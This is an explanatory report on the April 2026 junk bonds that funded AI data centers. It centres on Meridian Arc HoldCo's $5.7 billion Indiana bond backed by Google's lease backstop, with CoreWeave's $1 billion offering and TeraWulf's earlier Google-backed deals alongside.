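# The $6.7 billion of Google-backed and CoreWeave junk bonds sold in April 2026

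## Junk bonds and AI data centers before April 2026

On 16 April 2026, two borrowers in the AI industry sold junk bonds with a combined face value of $6.7 billion. Junk bonds, also called high-yield bonds, have credit ratings below investment grade, which means rating agencies see a higher risk that the borrower will not pay. Investors want more interest in return. The larger sale, $5.7 billion at 6.25 percent a year, will fund two data centers in Sullivan County, Indiana. The borrower, Meridian Arc HoldCo, belongs to a joint venture between Fluidstack, a cloud company that will rent both buildings, and Next Frontier, an affiliate of the investment firm Coatue. Google has promised to cover the rent if Fluidstack fails to pay. CoreWeave, which rents out computers full of AI chips, borrowed the other $1 billion by adding to a 9.75 percent bond it had sold a week before. CoreWeave (2026) said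 the money was for general corporate spending, including repaying older debt.

Google issued neither bond. Meridian Arc HoldCo LLC issued the $5.7 billion bond, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Meridian Arc HoldCo's US$5.7 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026). The law firm traces the company's ownership to Next Frontier, its client, and Fluidstack, and lists no Google company in the chain. Meridian Arc owes the bondholders their interest and principal, while Google's promise concerns the lease. Several summaries of the day's news wrongly name Google as an issuer. *CoreWeave & Google Raise $6.7B in Junk Bonds for AI Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-generated article from gentic.news, attributes $5.7 billion of a joint offering to Google, although the two bonds were sold separately on the same day. Newsquawk's *Google (GOOGL) linked data centres selling record USD 5.7bln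 junk bond* refers to "Google's recent issuance". Google borrows for itself under its own name and on a larger scale. ServerNews (2026) reported that it raised $32 billion from bonds in February 2026, towards capital spending that it expected to reach $185 billion in the year.

### Coupon, price and yield

A bond is a loan split into pieces that investors can trade. Each piece has a face value, which the borrower repays on a fixed date (the maturity), and a coupon, the fixed yearly interest as a percentage of face value. Dealers quote prices per 100 of face value, so a bond at 102 costs $1.02 per dollar of face value. A price of 100 is called par.

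A bond's coupon is fixed but its price changes, so a later buyer can earn more or less than the coupon rate. *Fixed Income Investments*, a bulletin for savers from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives an example. A ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a 3 percent coupon pays $30 a year. A year after it is issued, market interest rates have risen from 3 to 4 percent. Few people will pay $1,000 for $30 a year when a new bond offers $40, so the price drops to $925. A buyer at that price still receives $30 a year, or 3.2 percent of the purchase price, and gains $75 when the borrower repays the $1,000 nine years later. The interest and the gain together yield 4 percent a year.

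That 4 percent is the yield to maturity, or simply the yield. Its exact definition is the rate at which all the remaining payments, discounted back to today, add up to the price. With eighteen half-years to go and a rate of 2 percent per half-year:

925 = 15/1.02 + 15/1.02² + … + 15/1.02¹⁸ + 1,000/1.02¹⁸

A lower price on the left requires a higher rate on the right, so yields rise when prices fall. Likewise, if market rates had fallen to 2 percent, the price of the SEC's bond would have risen to $1,082. CoreWeave's buyers paid 102 on 16 April, so their yield was somewhat below the 9.75 percent coupon.

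The Treasury bond in the SEC's example, a loan to the US government, loses value only because interest rates have risen. A junk bond can also lose value because investors come to doubt that the borrower will repay. The spread isolates the effect of that doubt. It is the bond's yield minus the yield on a benchmark, usually Treasury bonds, and is measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Chavez-Dreyfuss (2026), writing for Reuters, put the spread on US junk bonds at 284 basis points on 27 April 2026, meaning the average junk borrower was paying 2.84 percentage points more than the government. The spread was 461 a year earlier, just after President Trump imposed global tariffs, and reached 2,000 in the 2008 financial crisis.

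### Ratings and collateral

Standard & Poor's rates borrowers, from strongest to weakest, as AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC and lower. The Moody's equivalents are Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B and Caa, and both agencies add finer grades within most of these. Schwab's *Guide to sub-investment grade/high yield bonds* gives the lowest investment-grade rating as BBB- or Baa3 and warns that a rating is an agency's opinion, not a guarantee. Bonds rated below BBB- or Baa3 are junk, and their risk varies widely. In the Moody's data that Fidelity's *High Yield Bonds* cites, a Baa bond had a 0.15 percent chance of defaulting within a year and a Ba bond had a 0.84 percent chance. For the lowest group, Caa to C, the chance was over 8 percent, about ten times the Ba rate.

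The order of claims determines how much investors get back after a default. Holders of a secured bond have a claim on named assets, such as a building and the land under it. Holders of an unsecured bond have no such claim, and share with other unsecured creditors whatever remains after any secured lenders take the value of their collateral. A bond can be senior whether or not it is secured. The SEC's *What Are Corporate Bonds?* explains that senior holders rank ahead of junior ones, though banks, suppliers or pensioners may have claims as high or higher. Both April bonds are senior, but Meridian Arc's are secured and CoreWeave's are unsecured.

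Investors also trade default risk separately, through credit default swaps. In these contracts, one party pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named borrower defaults. The fee, quoted in basis points a year, rises as investors worry more about that borrower.

### Selling to institutions

Neither bond was offered to the general public. A company that sells bonds to the public normally has to register them with the SEC and publish a prospectus. Rule 144A allows the sale of unregistered bonds to "qualified institutional buyers", in practice large investors such as funds and insurers, and a companion rule, Regulation S, covers buyers outside the United States. Usually a bank, called the "initial purchaser" in the legal papers, buys the whole issue from the borrower and immediately resells it to these investors. Cahill (2026) acted for the initial purchaser in the Indiana deal. The procedure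 is quick, but it gives outsiders less information, because the full offering document goes to prospective buyers and need not appear in the SEC's public files. Ordinary savers mostly own such bonds through funds.

Before the terms are final, the bank suggests a price range and collects investors' orders in a list called the order book. Borrowers typically want orders for several times the amount on sale, as The Business Times' *BlackRock raises US$12.5 billion of debt for Meta data centre* notes, because the bank can then move the price in their favour. On 16 April, the Indiana and CoreWeave sales both closed at the end of the range that was better for the borrower. Wallstreetcn's *Two Bond Issuances in One Week!* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, gave the ranges as 6.25 to 6.375 percent for the Indiana coupon and 101.5 to 102 for CoreWeave's price. Order books somewhat overstate demand, because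 a fund that expects to receive a third of what it asks for has good reason to ask for more than it wants.

### Who needs the money

Three kinds of company build and run the computing capacity behind AI. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and computing companies, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They have big profits from other businesses and high credit ratings, but they have begun to borrow heavily. Morgan Stanley analysts thought that AI-related debt sales could reach $400 billion in 2026 as hyperscalers turned to debt to pay for construction, according to The DESK's *Surging issuance reflects confidence overcoming uncertainty* (2026).

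Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Developers put up the buildings. Gorbounov and Amdekar (2026), in *AI Infrastructure From Zero to $100B and Beyond*, distinguish the two by what they own. A developer owns the "powered shell", meaning the building with its electricity supply, and leases it to a tenant who provides the computers. A neocloud owns the chips and other hardware. Gorbounov and Amdekar count more than $107 billion of debt raised by early May 2026 by AI infrastructure companies with junk ratings or no rating, including loans committed but not yet paid out. The seven largest might need over $400 billion more within four years to build the projects they have publicly announced.

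Such companies were unlikely to get an investment-grade rating on their own record. The SEC's *What Are High-yield Corporate Bonds?* lists the usual issuers of junk bonds: companies with heavy debts, companies in trouble, and young companies with unproven operating histories. A developer with an undeveloped site in Indiana has no operating history and will collect no rent until it has a building to lease. Power stations and toll roads are traditionally funded through project finance, in which a group of banks lends against the future income of one asset. But data centers now need more money than project finance can supply, according to White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026). Project lenders have already lent as much as they can to the companies leading the expansion, and the property firm JLL expects the world's data centers to need up to $3 trillion of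 investment by 2030. Junk bonds let developers raise money from a different group of investors.

A neocloud has revenue, but it spends far more than that on new chips, and it borrows every way it can. *Tens of billions in days* (Estrada, 2026) describes how, within days in early April, CoreWeave signed a $21 billion contract with Meta, raised roughly $3.5 billion from bonds that holders can convert into shares, and enlarged a junk bond sale because of strong demand. It had also secured an $8.5 billion loan. Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar, told Estrada that an increase of one or two percentage points in the overall interest cost could "completely break the business model". ServerNews put CoreWeave's total debt at $21.6 billion at the end of 2025, so two extra percentage points on all of it would add $432 million a year. The difference between a 6 percent loan and a 9 percent bond can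 determine whether such a company survives, which is why neoclouds try so hard to borrow against another company's credit.

### Project bonds and company bonds

The two bonds of 16 April are examples of two ways of borrowing. A project bond is issued by a company whose only business is one project, and is repaid from that project's income. A company bond is a debt of the whole business, which can use the money as it likes and repay it from any revenue. Gorbounov and Amdekar found that CoreWeave was the only AI infrastructure company to have sold junk-rated company bonds. The developers had all used project bonds.

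A bond sale by Fleet Data Centers earlier in 2026 is a simple example of the project type. It raised $3.8 billion at 5.875 percent for a single data center in Storey County, Nevada, with 200 megawatts of critical IT load. This is the usual measure of a data center's size, and it counts the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and losses. One tenant has leased the entire building for 197 months, or just over 16 years. Fleet did not name the tenant but disclosed that it has an AA- rating and a market value above $3 trillion. The lease is "triple net", so the tenant pays taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. Investors in these bonds mainly need to judge whether the building will be ready on time and whether the tenant will pay, and Fleet's other plans matter little to them.

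Contracts for such bonds contain protections that ordinary junk bonds lack, and White & Case describes the main ones. The tenant's rent goes into a "lockbox", an account controlled by a trustee, who sets aside the money for the bondholders before the owner can use the rent. The issuer must often also offer to buy back bonds with half of any surplus cash before it pays its owners a dividend. Some deals also have a backstop, which is a promise by a stronger company, such as Google in Indiana, to pay the contracted rent if the tenant does not.

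None of these devices helps much if the data center is late or never finished, because most of them deal with rent, and an unfinished data center earns none. A project bondholder also relies on only one site and one tenant, while a holder of CoreWeave's bond has a claim on a company with many of each. Investors in the first project bonds seem to have priced in the difference. Gorbounov and Amdekar observed that spreads on AI infrastructure debt remained wide for its ratings even after narrowing somewhat in later trading. Part of that extra yield may be compensation for novelty, as no bond of this kind had yet been repaid in full.

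### The market in April 2026

Both borrowers sold their bonds in a market that had only just reopened. The United States and Israel had begun air strikes on Iran at the end of February, oil prices jumped, and investors who had counted on lower interest rates in 2026 no longer expected them until 2027. In March even companies with investment-grade ratings sold no bonds for three consecutive trading sessions, a pause that Bloomberg's *High-Grade Borrowers Jump Back Into Bond Market After Halt* (2026) called unusual. Junk borrowers fared worse, as their market and the related one for risky company loans stalled in early April while lenders reassessed the risks, according to Octus' *Deal pipeline beginning to recover with Yahoo!, Sophos, leaving dealmakers cautiously optimisitic* (2026).

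The damage and the recovery are both visible in the average yield on US bonds with a single-B rating, the middle of the junk range, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes daily in FRED's *ICE BofA Single-B US High Yield Index Effective Yield*:

| Date (2026) | Average single-B yield |
|---|---|
| 27 February, the eve of the war | 6.85% |
| 27 March, the peak | 7.76% |
| 16 April, the day of the two sales | 6.96% |
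| 17 April | 6.83% |

Within three weeks of the peak, borrowing costs had returned to about their prewar level. The Indiana coupon was below that day's single-B average, and CoreWeave's was almost three percentage points above it. The cost of default insurance had risen along with borrowing costs. An index of credit default swaps on US junk borrowers rose from 316 basis points at the end of December to 373 on 2 April, according to ION Analytics.

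Fear of default was probably the smaller part of the shock. Bloomberg's *Yield Bets Pay Off for Traders Willing to Tune Out War Risks* reported that yields on European investment-grade company bonds rose by as much as 70 basis points in March, while spreads had widened by only 16 since the war began. Most of the rise came from government bond yields. Investors who believed in a truce could therefore lock in a higher income from much the same companies, and by mid-April they were buying again. Octus found that they were still selective, and that deals went through only for borrowers who could withstand more bad news from the war and more inflation.

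US junk bond sales for AI infrastructure reached $26.6 billion in the first four months of 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to PitchBook data cited by White & Case. The Indiana bond made up more than a fifth of that amount. White & Case's *US high yield holds firm as Europe and Asia falter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of $27 billion for the same months. The article describes data centers as the main support for US junk bond sales in the first quarter, when total sales rose by more than a third from a year earlier, to $76.4 billion, while European sales fell by almost 40 percent. Two very large corporate takeovers also helped, as did the small share of software companies among US junk bond issuers, at a time when new AI tools were reducing the value of software businesses.

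Lawyers and bankers expected the pace to continue. Morgan Stanley estimated that $40 billion to $50 billion of data-center borrowing was waiting to come to market in the near term. A week after the Indiana sale, on which the law firm Cahill had worked, Cahill lawyer Ariel Goldman said that deals of this size would mean "going to every pocket of the market" (Cahill, *Ariel Goldman Quoted on Surge in AI Data Center Bond Issuance*, 2026).

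## TeraWulf in 2025: how Google came to back another company's rent

Eight months before the Indiana bond sale, Google made a similar promise to TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner in New York State. TeraWulf earns bitcoin by running computers around the clock, which takes a lot of electricity. Its Lake Mariner site in Barker, near Buffalo, had 500 megawatts of power available, and AI companies were looking for sites like it. On 13 August 2025 a TeraWulf subsidiary, Akela Data, agreed to build two data centers there and lease them to Fluidstack. Rent on each building would start when TeraWulf finished it and run for ten years. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, includes the text of Google's promise and shows in detail how such a backstop works.

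TeraWulf expected the two buildings to provide just over 200 megawatts of critical IT load and to bring in about $3.7 billion over the ten years. Construction would cost $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, or up to about $2 billion in total. Lenders had to believe that Fluidstack, a start-up founded in 2017, would still be paying rent in 2036. To reassure them, Google agreed to backstop $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations. In return, TeraWulf gave Google warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price. They covered 41 million shares, about 8 percent of the company, at one cent each.

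Fluidstack also had 30 days to claim a third building, and it did. TipRanks' *TeraWulf announces Fluidstack expansion with 160 MW CB-5 lease* reports that this added 160 megawatts, raised Google's backstop by $1.4 billion to $3.2 billion, and gave Google warrants for another 32.5 million shares. Google's "pro forma" stake, which counts the warrants as if Google had already turned them into shares, rose to about 14 percent. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*, a notice from TeraWulf's law firm, reports that contracted revenue rose to $6.7 billion over ten years, or $16 billion if Fluidstack also uses its two five-year extensions.

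### The $3.2 billion bond

TeraWulf borrowed against these leases in October 2025. Its subsidiary WULF Compute sold $3.2 billion of 7.75 percent senior secured bonds at par, due in 2030 (TeraWulf, 2025). The interest comes to $248 million a year. TheEnergyMag's *TeraWulf Prices Record $3.2B Bond Deal at 7.75%* (2025) called the sale the largest debt financing by a bitcoin miner for AI expansion.

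This was a project bond, and Google does not guarantee it. WULF Compute's own subsidiaries do, including Akela Data, the landlord in the Fluidstack leases, according to TipRanks' *TeraWulf announces proposed offering of $3.2B senior secured notes*. Bondholders have first claim on nearly everything these companies own.

Moody's gave WULF Compute a corporate family rating, an opinion on the company's debts taken together, of Ba2, two steps below investment grade. Moody's *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing* cites Google's support and several protections in the bond as strengths. WULF Compute must repay part of the debt in installments before 2030, keep a reserve for interest and repayments, and respect limits on further borrowing. Moody's weighed these strengths against the risks of construction, dependence on a few tenants, and the company's experience in the sector.

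Contracted revenue from the leases averages $670 million a year. TeraWulf expected to keep 85 percent of the revenue from the first two buildings after site costs, and the third lease has the same economic terms. That would leave about $570 million a year, more than twice the interest. But WULF Compute owed interest from October 2025, and Fluidstack owes no rent on a building until TeraWulf finishes it.

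The leases also outlast the bond by about six years. WULF Compute will probably have to borrow again to repay whatever the installments have not covered by 2030. It therefore faces refinancing risk, the risk that new lenders will refuse or will ask for more than it can afford.

### If Fluidstack stops paying

Normally, Fluidstack pays rent to Akela through a lockbox, and the bondholders' interest comes out of that money first. If Fluidstack misses a payment, Akela has to tell Google before it can end the lease. Google may then pay the missing rent to prevent a default, but at this point it doesn't have to. It has 15 days to announce that it will pay, and 30 days from Akela's invoice to do so.

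Google's obligation begins when missed rent becomes a formal default under the lease, or when Fluidstack becomes insolvent. Google then has 30 days to check the facts and decide what to do.

| Google's choice | When it is available | What Google pays | What Google gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the lease | Always | The overdue rent, then future rent as it falls due | The data center, as its tenant |
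| End the lease | After six years, or if the installed equipment can use less than half of the agreed power | A single termination fee | A share in Akela, the landlord |
| Postpone the decision | If Fluidstack has missed rent but is not insolvent | Whatever rent Fluidstack fails to pay | Any of that rent that Akela later recovers from Fluidstack |

If Google does not choose in time, the contract treats it as having ended the lease or, if that option is not available, as having taken the lease over.

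The six-year condition is important to the bondholders because a lease that starts in 2026 reaches its sixth anniversary in 2032, two years after the bond matures. Until that anniversary, Google must become the tenant unless the building is less than half equipped, in which case it can pay the fee instead. TeraWulf did not mention this restriction in its own summary of the agreement, which makes it look as if Google can freely choose between the fee and the lease.

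If Google ends the lease, Akela sets the termination fee, up to a maximum that depends on the date. Google pays the fee directly into an account specified in a separate agreement with Akela's lenders, so TeraWulf cannot spend the money first. The deadlines allow up to 90 days between Akela's notice of default and the payment, and the bond's reserve account can help cover such a gap.

The fee also buys Google a share of Akela, the landlord, equal to the fee divided by the total cost of developing the site. If the site had cost $2 billion and Google paid $1.5 billion, Google would own 75 percent. Like any owner's share, Google's would rank behind the bondholders' claims.

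### What Google guarantees, and what it does not

If Fluidstack defaults, Google owes the landlord either the rent, as the new tenant, or a termination fee. Google does not guarantee the bond itself, but the bondholders benefit indirectly, because WULF Compute pays them out of the rent and the fee goes to an account the lenders have agreed on.

If Google ends the lease, it owes at most the termination fee. If it takes over the lease, that cap no longer applies and Google owes the rent as it falls due, although it also gains a right to end the lease early. TeraWulf published neither the schedule of fees nor the terms of this right, so outsiders cannot calculate what Google would owe in a given year. The headline figure of $3.2 billion is less than half of the $6.7 billion in contracted revenue and equals the face value of the bond. Google probably sized its promise to protect the lenders,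 not to replace all of TeraWulf's expected income. TeraWulf described the backstop as support for "project-related debt financing".

*GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly report from Google's parent company, Alphabet, states that the potential cost of its data-center backstops declines as the tenants meet their obligations. Google's exposure to Fluidstack's rent therefore falls with each month that Fluidstack pays.

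The largest gap in the protection is the construction period. Each backstop takes effect only when its lease starts, so if TeraWulf never finishes a building, Google owes nothing for it. Google agreed to pledge its warrants to the project's lenders until the backstop begins, which gives the lenders something to seize if the project fails. But the warrants are weak collateral, because a failed project at Lake Mariner would probably also bring down TeraWulf's share price.

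Google also does not have to step in if Fluidstack breaks the lease in a way other than by not paying rent or becoming insolvent, though it may choose to take over the lease. Google can cancel the whole agreement if Akela has seriously misstated certain facts and does not correct the problem within ten business days. If Fluidstack pays its rent every month but WULF Compute cannot refinance in 2030, the bondholders have no claim on Google. These terms apply to Lake Mariner, and Google's later backstops, including the one in Indiana, do not all follow them.

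### What each side gained

Google's backstop let TeraWulf borrow on better terms than Fluidstack's credit alone would have supported. The size of the benefit can't be measured, because TeraWulf sold no identical bond without the backstop. Later deals show that this kind of borrowing became cheaper. Google also provided a $1.3 billion backstop for TeraWulf's joint venture with Fluidstack at Abernathy, Texas (Paul, Weiss, *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack*). The venture sold a $1.3 billion bond due in 2030 with a coupon of 7.25 percent (Paul, Weiss, *TeraWulf Joint Venture Completes $1.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering*, 2025). Four months later, the Indiana borrower paid 6.25 percent. Investors may have been getting used to these contracts, but the projects, the terms and the market had changed too.

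TeraWulf's coupon also understates what the money cost, because the company gave Google the right to about 14 percent of its shares for almost nothing. TeraWulf's other shareholders bear that expense.

Fluidstack secured more than 360 megawatts of computing space without having to pay for the buildings. Google got the shares, and if Fluidstack failed, Google might also get finished data centers with a power supply, which it could use itself or sublet, without having to find the land or build them.

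Google also had its own AI chips to sell. These tensor processing units, or TPUs, compete with Nvidia's chips. In June 2026 The Straits Times' *Google's backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic* reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would use TPUs at five data centers where Google backstops the lease, including Lake Mariner, Abernathy and the Indiana site. (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars and equals US$35 billion.) Wallstreetcn's *Google's Off-Balance Sheet Guarantees Surge Sixfold in Nine Months to $43.8 Billion* (2026) describes the backstops as a trade for chip orders. On this account, a default at Lake Mariner would cost Google money both as guarantor and as a supplier with less demand for its chips.

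### The backstops in Alphabet's accounts

Google had repeated the arrangement many times by the autumn of 2026. Alphabet's filing for the third quarter shows $48.0 billion of signed data-center backstops on 30 September, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*. Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion that it had not yet signed. El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros* adds two related commitments from the same filing. Alphabet had guaranteed $16.2 billion in connection with energy, largely for partners' purchases of electrical equipment, and might have to buy back up to $6.6 billion of AI chip systems from customers. The four amounts add up to $98.5 billion. (Sean puts the last two together and describes the whole $22.8 billion as power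 guarantees.)

Alphabet accounts for its signed data-center backstops as credit derivatives, a category that includes credit default swaps, and not as debt. Alphabet is the party that pays out under these backstops, and it reports two very different figures for that obligation.

The notional amount, the most that Alphabet could have to pay under the default scenarios in its contracts, was $43.8 billion on 30 June 2026. The fair value, which Alphabet estimates from factors including the chance of default and its own rights under the agreements, was $815 million, less than 2 percent of the notional amount. Only the fair value counts as a liability on the balance sheet, under accrued expenses and other liabilities. The notional amount appears in the notes to the accounts, separately from the table of the company's debts. Alphabet's long-term debt on the same date was $98.2 billion.

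### Prudent support or hidden borrowing?

Some credit analysts regard the backstops as a sensible use of a very strong balance sheet. Jordan Chalfin of the research firm CreditSights argued that the notional amount should not cause much alarm, according to 莊's *Google表外擔保暴增至438億美元！豪賭AI、換取TPU銷售動能*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information. If a tenant fails, Google can usually take over the lease and use or sublet the scarce computing space, and its exposure shrinks over the years. Alphabet can also afford a large bill. The entire $48.0 billion equals about three months of its operating cash flow, which was about $185 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, according to Barchart's *Google Piles On Off-Balance-Sheet Risk to Fuel Its AI Chip Push*.

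Barchart's article also gives reasons for suspicion. It cites an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei that found about $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations at the four largest cloud companies. If Alphabet had borrowed $48 billion to build the same data centers itself, its reported debt would be roughly 50% higher. Alphabet also has less spare cash than its income suggests. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent $132.0 billion on capital projects, more than the $127.1 billion its operations brought in.

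Alphabet received no loan, has nothing to repay unless a tenant defaults, and publishes the maximum amount every quarter, so "hidden borrowing" is not quite the right term. A more serious objection is that many tenants could fail together. In *FluidStack and the GPU Financing Problem*, Friedman compares Google with the bond insurers MBIA and Ambac, which guaranteed debts across thousands of deals before 2008. Those guarantees looked safe because they were spread over so many deals. Then the housing market fell, claims came in on many deals at once, and Ambac went bankrupt. Friedman accepts that Google is far stronger than the insurers were, but he worries that outsiders cannot see how much it has promised or whether the same event would trigger all the promises.

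Alphabet addresses the first half of that concern by reporting a quarterly total, though it does not name the tenants or developers it covers. The second half remains, because Fluidstack is the tenant at several of these sites and Anthropic is the user of the chips at five. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, the tenants could default together, and Google would take over space that few others wanted. The value of that space, which is Chalfin's main reassurance, would then be lowest just when Google had to rely on it.

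Even so, a bondholder at Lake Mariner has more reason to worry about whether Google will owe anything than about whether it can pay. By the summer of 2026, 莊 reported, Google had backed about ten projects with a combined 2.4 gigawatts of capacity, but none of the guarantees was in force yet because construction was unfinished. TeraWulf had planned to have its first 40 megawatts running by the end of June.

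## The $5.7 billion bond for the Indiana data centers

Fluidstack is a tenant in Indiana, as it is at Lake Mariner, but in Indiana it also owns part of the joint venture that will own the buildings. Its stake is 49.9 percent, according to New Project Media's *Data center start-up Potentia behind 2.1 GW Indiana project*. Frontier Holdings Indiana, a company linked to Coatue, owns the other 50.1 percent. The venture, Meridian Compute, owns Meridian Arc HoldCo through other companies.

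| Company | Role in the Indiana deal |
|---|---|
| Meridian Arc HoldCo | Issued the bond and owes the bondholders their money |
| Next Frontier (linked to Coatue) | Owns 50.1 percent of the venture |
| Fluidstack | Owns 49.9 percent of the venture and will rent both data centers |
| Google | Covers the rent if Fluidstack does not pay it |
| Morgan Stanley | Sold the bond to investors as the only lead bank |

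Morgan Stanley had also led the bond sale for Fluidstack's Abernathy venture with TeraWulf, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025). In Indiana, Next Frontier has the role TeraWulf had in Abernathy, and the bond is more than four times as large.

Cooley (2026), Fluidstack's law firm, confirms that Fluidstack will lease both buildings, so it will pay rent to a landlord it half owns. If the rent rises by $10 million a year, Fluidstack pays $10 million more as a tenant and can expect about $5 million back as an owner, as long as Meridian Arc has kept up its payments on the bond. Next Frontier is not a tenant, so it gains from a higher rent.

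Fluidstack's double role matters most to bondholders if the company goes bankrupt, because the project would lose its tenant and one of its two owners at once. Each owner has also guaranteed $100 million towards finishing construction, and Fluidstack's guarantee would be worth little when the project might need it.

### Fluidstack and Coatue

Fluidstack is small relative to its commitments as a tenant. In July 2026, it raised $830 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Fluidstack raises $830M at $7.5B valuation* (2026). Situational Awareness, a fund that specializes in AI, led the round. One year's interest on the Indiana bond would equal 43 percent of the money raised, and Fluidstack also owes or will owe rent at other sites.

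Fluidstack wants to build data centers as well as rent them. Large projects take several years, but Fluidstack says on its website that it aims to build 250-megawatt data centers within six months of breaking ground. The larger of the two Indiana buildings is almost exactly that size. Fluidstack hopes to meet this goal by assembling data centers from factory-made modules. SiliconANGLE worked out part of the plan from the company's job advertisements, which describe robots that weld and paint the parts. Fluidstack's website also shows the logos of Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta as companies it builds with.

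Coatue is an investment firm with about $70 billion under management, known for large bets on technology stocks and start-ups. Its founder, Philippe Laffont, oversees Next Frontier and has invested his own money in it alongside Coatue's management company and outside investors, according to Mint's *AI Investor Coatue Joins Data-Center Frenzy With New Venture to Buy Land*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. Next Frontier was founded in 2025 and started buying land in 2026. It could eventually spend tens of billions of dollars and is discussing further projects with Fluidstack.

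Coatue also has large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that need the most computing power. In February 2026 it co-led an investment that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and it has advised Anthropic on its data-center strategy.

### Who will use the computers

The law firms that announced the bond sale named the tenant but not the company whose AI models will run in the buildings. Mint reported that Next Frontier was aiming its data centers at customers "including Anthropic", which describes a sales target, not a contract. Two months after the sale, The Straits Times provided the most direct evidence by listing the Indiana site among five where Anthropic would use Google's chips.

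Fluidstack's $50 billion deal with Anthropic is weaker evidence. Fluidstack (2025) announced the deal in November 2025 and named New York and Texas as locations, "with more sites to come". Sullivan County could be one of those later sites, but that is an inference from the timing and the companies involved. Anthropic uses a much larger campus in Indiana that is easy to confuse with this one. That campus is at the other end of the state, and Amazon owns the chips there (Epoch AI, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*).

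A data center's user can be hard to identify even after the site opens. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that 42 megawatts of computers were running at Lake Mariner, but its *Anthropic Lake Mariner* calls Anthropic only the "likely" user.

Even if Anthropic uses the Indiana site, it owes the bondholders nothing. But a fall in its demand for computing could hurt them indirectly, by reducing Fluidstack's income and the value of Coatue's investments at the same time.

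### The terms and the sale

The five-year senior secured bond for the Indiana data centers pays 6.25 percent a year and matures in 2031. Morgan Stanley began marketing it on 15 April and sold it at par the next day. Investors ordered $19 billion of the bonds, 3.3 times the amount on sale. At the top of the proposed coupon range, Meridian Arc would have paid another $7 million a year in interest.

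According to Latham & Watkins, Meridian Arc will use the money to buy about 140 acres in New Lebanon, a community in Sullivan County, and to build two data centers with 245 and 185 megawatts of critical IT load, plus a substation to supply them. The rest will go to fees and debt reserves.

Meridian Arc needs the reserves because the first computer hall is not expected to open until July 2027. Interest for the roughly 15 months before then comes to about $445 million. The company has no other business to pay it from, so bondholders will probably receive their first interest payments out of the money they lent.

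The bond contract, which Meridian Arc did not have to publish, also contains a repayment schedule and call terms. The call terms set when the company may repay early and how much extra it must then pay. Early repayment helps a borrower if interest rates fall, but investors lose a higher coupon than they could then get elsewhere.

Similar bonds give some idea of what the contract may require. Fleet Data Centers (2026) sold a $4.6 billion secured bond on 29 April, also due in 2031, with a 6.5 percent coupon. Fleet must repay 2.5 percent of that debt each year. TeraWulf's 2025 bond also requires installments, and White & Case says data-center deals commonly include offers to buy back bonds with surplus cash. At Fleet's repayment rate, Meridian Arc would still owe about $5 billion when its bond matured.

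Latham & Watkins, citing the debt-market data service LCD, called the bond the largest AI-driven financing in the high-yield market. On 4 May, after Fleet's sale, Cahill (2026) still ranked it as the largest junk bond for a data center. White & Case, citing Bloomberg, ranked it the same way in the middle of the year. Investment-grade bonds for data centers can be much larger. Bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus raised about $27 billion in October 2025.

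### Interest, rent and leverage

At 6.25 percent, interest on $5.7 billion is about $356 million a year. Whether the rent will cover this depends partly on how much the campus costs to build, because Meridian Arc has a "yield-on-cost" lease, which sets the tenant's yearly rent at an agreed percentage of the development cost. If construction costs more than planned, the rent rises too, up to a limit.

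The owners contributed about $505 million when the sale closed, bringing the project's total funding to $6.2 billion. The interest equals 5.7 percent of that total, so if the lease yield applied to the full $6.2 billion, a 5.7 percent yield would cover the interest but leave nothing to repay debt. A 9 percent yield, for example, would bring in $558 million a year, or 1.6 times the interest.

Debt makes up about 92 percent of the project's funding, and the owners put in the other 8 percent. If the finished campus sold for 20 percent less than it cost, the owners would lose their entire investment and the bondholders would get back about 87 cents on the dollar. The bondholders could get much less if the campus were sold half-built.

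Even the 8 percent overstates the cushion, because some of the $6.2 billion will not buy anything that creditors could later sell. After the $445 million of early interest, about $5.8 billion is left for land, buildings, equipment and fees, which is only slightly more than the $5.7 billion of debt.

Meridian Arc borrowed about $13.3 million per megawatt of critical IT load, so the bondholders would need to sell the campus for at least that much per megawatt to recover their principal in full, before legal costs and unpaid interest. TeraWulf's $3.2 billion bond is just under $9 million per megawatt, and Fleet's April bond is $23 million. The comparison is rough because landlords differ in how much equipment they supply, and some also use money from other sources.

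### Repaying the debt in 2031

Rent is very unlikely to repay the whole bond by 2031. Meridian Arc has five years from the sale and will collect no rent for more than one of them. Even the first hall will have been open for less than four years by then. If the leases lasted ten years, as they do at Lake Mariner, and the bondholders were willing to wait that long, paying off $5.7 billion at 6.25 percent would still take about $784 million a year, or 12.6 percent of the project's cost.

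It will therefore have to refinance most of the debt or sell the campus. Each additional percentage point of interest on $5.7 billion costs $57 million a year. If new lenders charged 9 percent, annual interest would rise to $513 million. In the example with $558 million of rent, that would leave $45 million a year for all other costs and for repaying the debt.

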